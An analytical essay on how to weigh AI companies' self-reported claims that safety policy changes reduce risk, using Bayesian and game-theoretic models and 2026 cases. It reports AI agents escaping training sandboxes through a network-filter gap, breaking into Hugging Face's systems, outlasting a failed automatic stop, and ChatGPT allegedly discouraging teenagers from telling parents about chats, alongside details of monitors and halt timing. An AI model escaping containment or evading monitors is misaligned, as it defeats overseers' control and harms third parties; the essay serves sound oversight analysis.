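# Evaluating organisations' self-reported claims that a safety policy change reduces risk

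## What a company asserts when it says a safety change reduces risk

Companies that build hazardous technology keep written rules for testing, restricting, securing and halting their products. They revise these rules often and tend to say that each revision lowers risk. Such a claim is a self-report that nobody independent of the company has checked. Regulators, customers and the public must decide how much to believe it, usually without seeing the records that would settle the question.

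AI companies are the most prominent current case. They write most of their own safety rules, hold most of the evidence about how well those rules work, and change them often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put five versions of its main safety policy into effect between February and July 2026.

### Frontier safety frameworks

An AI company sets out these rules in a frontier safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one following the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

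Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and lists the safeguards it must have once a model crosses that threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI itself judges what counts as sufficient. A group of its leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

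Companies began writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic (2026) still called its RSP a voluntary framework when it rewrote the policy in February. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give theirs to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) responded to these legal duties in May with a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and kept its older framework as the foundation. The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. Because companies write their own frameworks, revising one may also change what the law can hold the company to.

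### Four claims in one sentence

"This change reduces risk" sounds like one claim. It contains at least four:

1. Adoption: the rule is in force.
2. Compliance: staff and systems do what the rule prescribes.
3. Effectiveness: the measure works when people carry it out.
4. Net reduction: total risk is lower than it would have been without the change.

Adoption is easy to establish because the evidence is a dated document. Anthropic keeps a public page with every version of the RSP since 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), so anyone can check in an afternoon what the company promised and when. Several versions come with a marked-up copy showing the edits.

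Evidence of compliance is inside the company, in test logs, calendars and minutes. Anthropic has listed how it fell short of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, which could make a model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, which may well be right, but no outsider could have learned of the lapses by reading the policy. The company then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The longer interval makes the policy easier to comply with, whether or not it reduces risk.

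A safety measure can fail even when a company complies with it perfectly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools) was training in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, when it found a gap in the network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, recounts the incident from the company's own report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had a filter, a monitor and an automatic stop, but only the monitor worked, and it takes a stress test or an accident to reveal such failures.

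Showing a net reduction in risk requires a different kind of evidence, about what everyone else would have done, and a company can't produce that evidence through internal testing.

### OpenAI's statement of November 2026

The September escape was the second that year to become public. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 18 November OpenAI set out its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them at length. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and relies on different protections at each stage. Three of the measures show that some of the four claims can hold up better than others.

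A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would allow no live internet access in frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*), so its adoption of the rule is not in doubt. Three barriers support the rule: a sandbox that limits what the model can access, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Checking compliance would mean inspecting network settings and traffic logs, which only someone with access to OpenAI's systems can do.

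Outsiders have one other source of evidence, the owners of the systems an escaped agent touches. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, says that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. But these owners can report only failures, and only the ones they notice, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that the barriers hold.

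OpenAI tests effectiveness by having teams of its strongest models try to break out of the barriers, which is the right sort of test. The informative figure would be how often they succeed now compared with before, but neither 日本時事新聞 nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives it in its account of the statement. EconoTimes does note that OpenAI did not go so far as to call its isolated environments impossible to breach. Incident counts would also help. California alleges at least 80 escapes from testing environments, and a fall in that number would be informative if outsiders also knew how many runs there were and trusted the reporting. At present, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements over which incidents to publish.

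The rule is also limited to research. 日本時事新聞 reports that once employees start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI itself describes this step as a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and stops a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The stop acts on the infrastructure that produces the output, so it does not depend on researchers writing a stop function into their programs. If Control Room goes down, output also stops.

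This is the easiest of the three measures to test because it includes a number. An inspector could order unannounced halts on real jobs, time them, and then switch Control Room off to see what happens. The inspector would need OpenAI's permission. Without it, a published log of such drills would be the next best evidence.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt. If somebody had ordered a halt in September when they acknowledged the alert, the agent would still have had about 15 minutes online before the 35 seconds began. That is far better than the two hours and forty minutes it actually had, but noticing and deciding would still account for nearly all of the time. OpenAI says that work now pauses automatically when a monitor detects internet contact, which would remove the human delay, but an automatic stop is what failed in September. Thirty-five seconds also may not be short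 when many agents are running. OpenAI mentions having run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem, and at that scale 35 seconds amounts to about 97 hours of one agent's work.

Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI has so far asked for less than a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers early guidelines for them. A review might leave behind only a decision, without a written argument that a critic could challenge line by line.

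Outsiders can check some evidence about public releases, because OpenAI publishes test results for its frontier models in a "system card" and has third parties test the most capable ones. They can examine much less about the earlier step, when a model moves from research to use by employees. OpenAI says it has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because they were not yet ready to pass its safety standards. If so, the process can delay a model, but outsiders see only the delay. To judge the process, they would need to know the pass mark, how many models fail it, and who can overrule a failure.

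Outside groups may become able to check some of this. Two days before the statement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the access much more restrictive than the "employee level" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

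These distinctions matter for OpenAI in particular because California alleges that the company assured the public before July that its experimental sessions ran under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were already getting out. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). These are one side's allegations, but if they hold up, OpenAI reported its own compliance and effectiveness when it had neither.

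### Lower than what?

Even if all three measures work as OpenAI describes them, whether they reduce risk depends on what the resulting risk is compared with. The right comparison is with what would have happened over the same period without the change. The more natural comparison, with last year, is wrong because models grow more capable and risk can rise despite a good rule.

The meaning of the claim also depends on whether it refers to absolute risk, which is the total in the world, or marginal risk, which is the part that one organisation's actions add to that total. Suppose three companies each have some independent chance per year of causing a given disaster. The figures below are invented.

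| Scenario | Company A | Company B | Company C | Added by A (percentage points) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.9 | 5.9% |
| A halves its risk, rivals carry on as before | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1.0 | 4.9% |
| A halves its risk, business moves to a C that cuts corners | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1.0 | 5.9% |
| A loosens its rules to keep pace, and its example makes rivals safer | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.4 | 5.4% |

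In the third row, A can truthfully announce that it has halved the risk it adds, even though the world is no safer. This can happen whenever a safety measure takes time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback. While it lasted, the pause lowered OpenAI's own risk, but its effect on total risk depends on what competitors did in the meantime.

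The fourth row is the argument for keeping up with rivals. A careful company that falls behind loses its influence over industry practice, regulation and research, so it may do more good at the frontier with weaker rules than behind it with strict ones. The logic is sound, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to go faster. The conclusion depends on the 1.5% figures, which assume that rivals become safer because A stayed in the race, and A's own safety records contain no evidence about whether they do.

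Companies have begun to refer to competitors in their safety policies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what other companies do, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. If a rival already sells a model with some dangerous ability, a second such model adds little risk, and its maker can honestly report a low marginal risk. The next company can then reason the same way from a slightly worse baseline.

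A company can also offset its own safety gains by taking more risks. OpenAI says that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed. If better containment leads a company to train models it would otherwise not have trained, the danger from those models cancels some of the risk reduction.

A claimed reduction in risk would be easier to check if the harms were frequent. A city that changes a speed limit can count crashes before and after, and compare itself with the city next door. Frontier frameworks address harms that are meant never to happen. In the table, company A has a 98% probability of a year without disaster before the improvement and 99% after it, so a year without disaster provides almost no evidence about which probability is correct. Aviation and nuclear power improved by studying their accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out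 that an irreversible or global harm would remove that way of learning. The July and September escapes are the nearest substitute. They provide evidence about whether one company's containment works, but estimating how much they raised the probability of a catastrophe, or how much lower it is now, requires a model of how escapes turn into disasters. For now, the people best placed to build that model work for the companies making the claim.

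## How much an interested party's word should change a belief

If an outsider can't see a company's records, how much the company's claim should change their belief depends on how likely the company would have been to make the same claim if it were false.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence comes in, turns this into arithmetic. Suppose an outsider gives a 40% chance that a certain safety policy change reduces risk. If it does, the company will say so 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the company will say so anyway 85% of the time. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

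Suppose 400 of 1,000 such changes reduce risk, and the company announces a reduction for 380 of them. It also announces a reduction for 510 of the 600 changes that don't reduce risk. Of the 890 announced reductions, 380 are real, so an announcement should raise an outsider's estimate of the probability that a change reduces risk from 40% to about 43%.

The likelihood ratio here is 95 divided by 85, or about 1.12. If safe systems pass some outside test five times as often as unsafe ones, the ratio for a pass is 5, and a pass raises the same outsider's belief much more, from 40% to about 77%.

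This reasoning doesn't assume that anyone lies. People who have spent months writing a new policy usually believe in it, and the 85% could all be sincere mistakes. If the people at a company are honest but always think their changes help, their claims have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and an outsider learns nothing from them about whether a change reduced risk.

In this example, silence is more informative than the announcement. The company says nothing about 20 of the good changes and 90 of the bad ones, so an outsider who hears nothing should lower their estimate that a change is good from 40% to 18%. Repeating the announcement adds almost nothing, because every restatement comes from the same source with the same motive. Someone who multiplied the odds by the same 1.12 for each of ten statements, such as a blog post, an interview or a speech, would wrongly reach 67%.

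Nobody has measured the 85%, and I suspect that trusting and suspicious readers of the same announcement disagree mainly about that number.

Public records can still give an upper bound on the ratio. Suppose they show that a company called 95% of its policy revisions improvements. If 40% really were, then even if the company praised every real improvement, it must also have praised about 92% of the other revisions, so the ratio can't exceed 1.09.

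### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Game theory can derive the value of a statement from what the speaker wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different goals. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver can't check it.

Here the sender is an AI company and the receiver is a regulator. The company knows how much its policy change reduces risk, a number θ between 0 (not at all) and 1 (as much as anyone could hope). The regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the company's message, the regulator chooses how far to relax its supervision, a number *a* on the same scale. It wants *a* to equal θ, so its loss is (*a* − θ)². The company wants a little more trust than it deserves, so its loss is (*a*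 − θ − *b*)², where *b* is its bias, and its ideal is *a* = θ + *b*.

When *b* is 0.1, the regulator can't rely on exact reports. If it took them at face value, a company whose true value is 0.5 would report 0.6. Once the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the company would start adding 0.2, and neither would ever settle on a fixed adjustment.

A vaguer message can survive. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone, the company in effect reports only which of a few ranges contains θ. Each boundary has to fall where the company is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives the rule for this version of the model:

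θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

With a single boundary, θ₁, the endpoints are θ₀ = 0 and θ₂ = 1. The rule becomes 1 = 2θ₁ + 4*b*, so θ₁ = ½ − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when *b* is 0.1.

So the company can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The regulator picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A company at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both. A company at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it is in its own interest to truthfully report "below". Splitting the scale into three ranges would require a bias below 1/12. At a bias of 1/4, the boundary falls to 0, so the low range disappears and the regulator can learn nothing from any message.

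The crude two-way message cuts the regulator's average loss by nearly two thirds, from 0.083 to 0.031. It also makes bad news more precise than good news, because "above 0.3" covers everything from a modest improvement to a perfect one.

This analysis applies to a real company only if the company wants just a little too much trust. A company that wants as much trust as it can get, whatever the truth, has no fixed *b*. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always prefers the same one of two actions, cheap talk conveys no information. An AI company has some reason to want less than total trust, because a serious accident could ruin it and harm its staff along with everyone else. But the company receives the revenue from an early release, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

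The bias also varies with the subject. A company loses a great deal if someone steals its model, so its interests mostly match the public's when it judges its own defences against theft. They match much less when it judges whether a model is safe enough to sell, so that judgement can deserve less belief, even when both appear in the same document.

### When silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied a sender who can withhold information but can't lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case, known as verifiable disclosure, at one end of a continuum and cheap talk at the other.

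When companies can prove their safety figures, outsiders can draw conclusions from a company's silence. In a simple example, five companies have barriers that stop 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attempted break-outs. Each knows its own figure, can prove it, and wants to look as safe as possible. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume the average, 50%, for each. The companies at 90% and 70% are safer than that, so they publish. Outsiders now know that the silent companies average 30%, so the company at 50% publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, so the company at 30% follows. Only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing, and everyone can work out its figure from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.

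If safety claims worked this way, nobody would need to force companies to publish anything. Several of the conditions fail, though.

The sender must be able to prove what it discloses. A company can prove that it adopted a safety policy, but it can't easily prove that it follows the policy, and it can't prove at all that the policy reduces risk overall.

Outsiders must also know that the company has the information. A company that stays silent may never have run the test, and one that expects a bad result can choose not to run it.

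Readers can safely treat an organisation's silence as bad news only if it has no innocent explanation, and in AI it often has one. An organisation may withhold details that would help attackers defeat a safeguard or competitors copy a model. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, lets developers redact their safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This partly solves the problem, because readers can see that something is missing and what kind of thing it is.

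Finally, the listener has to notice that something was left out. This is easy with five companies and one known figure, but hard when outsiders don't know which tests exist. A mandatory list of headings helps, because an empty section is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a blog post. Under the same section of the code, for example, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

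The conditions come closest to holding when an investigator asks for specific records that a company is known to have. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegation is right, an unfavourable inference seems fair, but not a strong one, because lawyers also tell innocent clients to hand over as little as possible.

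### Statements that cost something

Most safety statements fall between the two extremes because a company can fake them, but only with effort or expense. In a 1973 paper on job-market signalling, Michael Spence explained when that burden makes a signal believable. Employers may pay graduates more even if their course taught them nothing useful. If able people find studying easier, a long enough course is worthwhile for them but not for others, so employers can use the degree to tell the two groups apart.

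An action is better evidence of safety when it would hurt an unsafe company more than a safe one. Suppose public trust is worth 10 units to any company. A company with sound barriers loses 3 units by letting inspectors in, mostly in staff time, while a company with leaky barriers loses 15 because the inspectors will find the leaks, so only the sound company invites them. Both companies lose almost nothing by issuing a press release, so both issue one.

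By this standard, delaying a product is a weaker signal than it looks. A delay like that of GPT-6.1 Astra costs a careless company as much revenue as a careful one, and products run late for many reasons. An expense that is the same for everyone can still carry some information. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who showed that a sender who can visibly waste money can communicate more than one who can only talk. This works when senders with better news have more to gain from the listener's trust and so are willing to waste more. For this to apply to a delay, outsiders would need to know roughly what it cost and be able to rule out ordinary lateness.

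*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic warned in its S-1, the registration document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company that keeps a position despite such risks is more likely to mean it. But a reputation for safety also attracts customers and staff, so the risks are a signal of sincerity only to the extent that they outweigh those benefits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took a cooler view of the filing, concluding that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

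Admissions against interest get their weight in a similar way. Suppose a company that has had a serious failure discloses it only 30% of the time, and a company that has had none falsely reports a failure 1% of the time. A confession then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which raises the probability of a failure from 20% to 88%. Cheap-talk theory also supports this. Wolitzky observes that a sender who is biased upwards can be believed when it confesses to the lowest possible value, since no sender with better news would want to imitate it.

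According to the attorney general, the count of more than 80 escapes in California's complaint came from OpenAI itself, which makes it an admission of this kind. The company had no motive to inflate the number and several to keep it low, so it is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Admitting something trivial, such as a late test, deserves much less credit, because it does the organisation little harm and can make the rest of a report look candid.

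A company's word also deserves more weight if it has kept past promises, but a broken promise lowers that weight more than a kept one raises it. Suppose a reliable company keeps 95% of its dated commitments and an unreliable one keeps 60%. Five kept promises in a row favour "reliable" by about 10 to 1, but a single broken promise favours "unreliable" by 8 to 1, nearly cancelling all five.

Outsiders can judge a company's record of keeping its promises only if they know the original dates. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety goals, which shows that in May 2026 it moved one deadline from 15 May to 30 September. Without the log, a reader in September might have counted that promise as kept. A company that always delivers its reports on time has shown that its statements about dates are reliable, but that is little evidence that it judges catastrophic risk well. A company may also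 keep many easy promises so that people will believe it on the one occasion when it has a lot to gain by breaking its word.

### Penalties for false statements

The law can create consequences for false claims that would otherwise have none. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such a statement about whether they implement and comply with their own frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

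Because of the exemption, the law adds the most weight to claims of compliance and the least to claims that a change has lowered total risk. Records show whether a company ran a test on the date it gave, so a company that gets this wrong will have trouble pleading good faith. Whether a measure works is partly a matter of judgement. Whether total risk is lower than it would otherwise have been is almost entirely a matter of judgement, and a company can be badly wrong about it in good faith.

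The ban on misstating catastrophic risk in California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) is also narrow. The act defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the ban does not cover false statements about smaller dangers.

A penalty discourages true statements along with false ones. A reader discussing *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on LessWrong objected that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is safer than saying something a court might call misleading. The opening example, with the outsider again starting at 40%, can show how much this matters.

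| | Company makes the claim if true | Company makes the claim if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the claim | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 43% | 18% |
| Penalty deters about half of false claims | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 61% | 5% |
| Penalty deters most false claims | 95% | 19% | 5.0 | 77% | 4% |
| Penalty deters many true claims too | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 57% | 28% |

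Even in the last row, the claims companies still make are stronger evidence than they were without a penalty. But the last column shows that silence has become a less reliable warning, because many companies with good news now keep quiet. The objection is a stronger argument for requiring particular disclosures alongside the ban, as SB 53 does, than against having the ban at all.

A more serious doubt is whether the penalty deters anyone. A company acting only on financial interest will compare the gain from a false statement with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A public finding that a company misled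 people would probably cost it far more in lost reputation than the fine would.

The chance that a false claim will be detected matters just as much, and it depends on what is claimed. A false claim about containment can be exposed when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, but there may never be evidence to expose one about what would have happened without a policy change.

General consumer-protection law carries larger stakes. In October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in state courts, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, and Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from telling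 their parents about their conversations with it. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Two months earlier, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over child safety on its platforms, so such suits can be a significant expense for a company.

Those eight suits concern a consumer product, so they bear only indirectly on claims about frontier safety policies. California's November suit is much more relevant because it challenges OpenAI's assurances about how it contained and monitored its models. Barmann reports that the suit is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. If California wins on the assurances, every AI company will have reason to check such statements before publishing them, and outsiders will have reason to give them more weight. Until a court rules,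 the suits show only that false safety statements carry some legal risk.

The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to the state's residents. The June suit includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). For a large company, the total could be trivial or enormous, depending on what a court counts as one violation. Personal liability could matter more, because the people who approve a safety statement can't pass that cost on to shareholders.

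Securities law, by contrast, encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over a registration document that leaves out a material one. Anthropic's S-1 spends 90 pages on risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that these include the possibility that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

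This warning is much weaker evidence than the admission against interest it resembles, because a warning in an S-1 protects the company that gives it. Any competent lawyer would have included the sentence whether the company's own estimate of the danger was high or low, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling AI systems as a fairly ordinary one.

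More specific passages deserve more attention. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of Anthropic's business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. That is awkward for a company that wants a reputation for caution, and it can be checked against later events. But some investors would also like to hear it, so the reader still has to ask whom the company was trying to please.

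### The opposite mistake

Outsiders would lose a lot of information if they ignored what companies say about their own safety. For example, they know how slowly OpenAI stopped the September escape because OpenAI reported it. Company staff read the logs, run the tests and usually see a failure first, though the victim sometimes finds out sooner, as Hugging Face did.

A company's safety claim is evidence against its policy change only if the likelihood ratio is below 1, meaning that companies whose changes don't work announce success more often than companies whose changes do. This is possible but needs its own argument. Some critics rely on it when they treat a safety claim as a sign of danger, on the principle that a company with nothing to hide wouldn't need to make one.

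Dismissing everything a company says can also make its statements uninformative. Wolitzky points out that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. A company that expects to be ignored gains nothing by choosing its words carefully, which gives the regulator good reason to ignore it. In the model with *b* at 0.1, both sides do better than this when the company reports whether its news is below or above 0.3 and the regulator acts on the report.

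Outsiders can learn more from a biased source by asking it to compare options. Wolitzky describes a result of Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh about a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which good the customer buys. The customer should ignore praise for either good, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller has no reason to lie about that. Learning which is better raises the probability that the customer buys from one half to two thirds. A regulator could likewise ask a company to rank its safeguards by how much it relies on them, or its models by how much its staff worry about them. Such a ranking is reliable only to the extent that the company doesn't care which option ranks higher. If one safeguard is much cheaper to run than another, the company will tend to favour it in the ranking, and Wolitzky doubts that the theoretical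 result holds when the source has even a small preference of this kind.

A second informed source helps too, even if it is also biased. Wolitzky gives a simple case in which a receiver asks two senders the same question and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both dislike. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, since a sender who lies while the other is truthful triggers that action. A regulator might question a company's managers and its engineers separately, and delay a release if their accounts conflict. Both groups would have to dislike the delay, which is plausible if both own shares. The method would fail if the second source were a competitor, who would welcome the delay.

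## Whether long published reasoning counts as evidence

Companies that claim a change reduces risk often publish their reasons, sometimes at length. For example, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky published a long essay on the company's 2026 rewrite of its RSP. A reader who discounts the claim because an interested company would probably have made it even if it were false still has to decide whether to discount the reasons as much.

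### Testimony and argument

A company that says its safeguards are stronger and asks readers to trust it is offering testimony. The value of that testimony depends on what the company knows, what it wants and how often it has been right. Readers can assess an argument without relying on the author's credibility if they can check its premises and the steps that lead from them to the conclusion. Neither the author's honesty nor the length of the text affects whether a proof is valid.

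OpenAI's account of the September escape, for example, gave the time of each step, so anyone could calculate how long the agent would have stayed online even with the new 35-second stop. The result is unflattering to OpenAI, and readers can reach it by trusting only the times OpenAI reported, not its judgement.

Most safety arguments need some trust. A company might write, "Our strongest models escaped in 2 of 500 attempts, so the barrier is sound." A reader can examine whether the figure supports the conclusion, and might object that the attackers had too little time. The reader still has to trust the company's count, but not its judgement of what "sound" means. Honest people are less likely to miscount than to misjudge, and a count leaves records that an inspector or a court can demand.

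Dismissing an argument because of who wrote it would therefore be a mistake. The author's motives don't affect whether each step follows from the last, but they do matter for premises the reader can't check and for anything the author left out.

### What publication adds

Publication lets in readers with different knowledge and different motives. Suppose an argument contains a serious mistake, and each competent critic who reads it closely has a 10% chance of finding it. Twenty critics working separately would find it 88% of the time. If critics also wrongly reject a sound argument 5% of the time, then a sound argument is about eight times as likely to survive as a flawed one. With only two critics, the ratio falls to 1.2. (The figures in these worked examples are again invented.)

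Published reasoning counts as evidence when critics have tried to refute it and failed, so a public document that nobody has read closely provides hardly any evidence. Length makes this worse because fewer people finish a long document. Capable outsiders who do read one can find real faults. For example, the evaluator METR found that a company's risk report did not support its conclusion.

A published argument also records what its author believed on a certain date. If a company loosens a rule because it expects rivals to have the same dangerous ability within a year, readers can check a year later whether they do. Without the text, the company could later justify the decision by whatever had turned out to be true. Readers can also cite the company's premises against it in other disputes. If it wrote that a certain test was too weak to rely on, it will find it awkward to rely on that test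 the next year.

Regulators and other companies can reuse a good argument even if they distrust the company that made it. They can apply a method for measuring escapes to their own systems and see whether it works.

These are good reasons to want companies to publish their reasoning, and to read it when they do. But they all depend on somebody checking the premises, so they don't justify being impressed by the number of reasons a company gives without checking any of them.

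### Why counting reasons misleads

Suppose ten considerations bear on whether a policy change reduces risk. Each has a 0.7 probability of being favourable if the change reduces risk and a 0.4 probability if it does not, independently of the others. The company publishes an essay that sets out four favourable considerations, all of them true. Each is 1.75 times as likely to be favourable if the change reduces risk (0.7 divided by 0.4), so the four together seem to favour the change by 1.75⁴, or about 9 to 1.

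Now suppose the other six considerations were unfavourable and the company left them out. The probability that a consideration is unfavourable is 0.3 if the change is good and 0.6 if it is bad, so each one halves the odds that the change is good, and six of them divide the odds by 64. All the considerations together then give odds of about 7 to 1 against the change, although the essay contains no false sentence.

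Readers rarely know what a company omitted. They may know only that it considered ten things and would publish the best four. They then learn from the essay only that at least four of the ten were favourable. That would be true of 99% of good changes and 62% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6. An outsider who starts with a 40% credence that the change is good can be justified in reaching three very different beliefs from the same four paragraphs, depending on what they know about how the company selected them.

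| What lies behind the four published points | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Only these four considerations existed | 9.4 | 86% |
| The company had ten and showed its best four | 1.6 | 52% |
| The company had ten, and the other six were unfavourable | 0.15 | 9% |

Making the essay longer hardly strengthens the evidence. If the company had twenty considerations and showed its best eight, a reader who counted those eight without allowing for the selection would arrive at a ratio of 88 to 1, when the correct ratio would be 1.7 to 1.

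Long published reasoning can be one-sided even when nobody has hidden anything. Staff who believe in a change look harder for reasons in its favour than for reasons against it, and they tend to stop looking once they have enough for an essay.

Someone other than the company can solve this problem by fixing the list of considerations in advance. If readers know the ten headings, and know that the company publishes every favourable result, they can count each missing result as unfavourable. Six favourable results out of ten would then support the change by nearly 2 to 1, and five would count against it by about as much. The theory of verifiable disclosure uses the same inference, treating silence as bad news.

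Length can also weaken an argument when every part of it has to be true. The case for loosening a rule to keep up with rivals has at least five premises:

- The company would fall behind without the change.
- Falling behind would cost it influence.
- It would use that influence to promote safety.
- Rivals would respond.
- Their improvement would outweigh the extra risk the company takes on.

If these five premises are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 59% (0.9⁵). To be 90% sure of all five, a reader would have to be about 98% sure of each. An author can therefore spend ten pages on each premise, convince the reader that every one is very probably true, and still have an argument that is only slightly more likely to hold than to fail.

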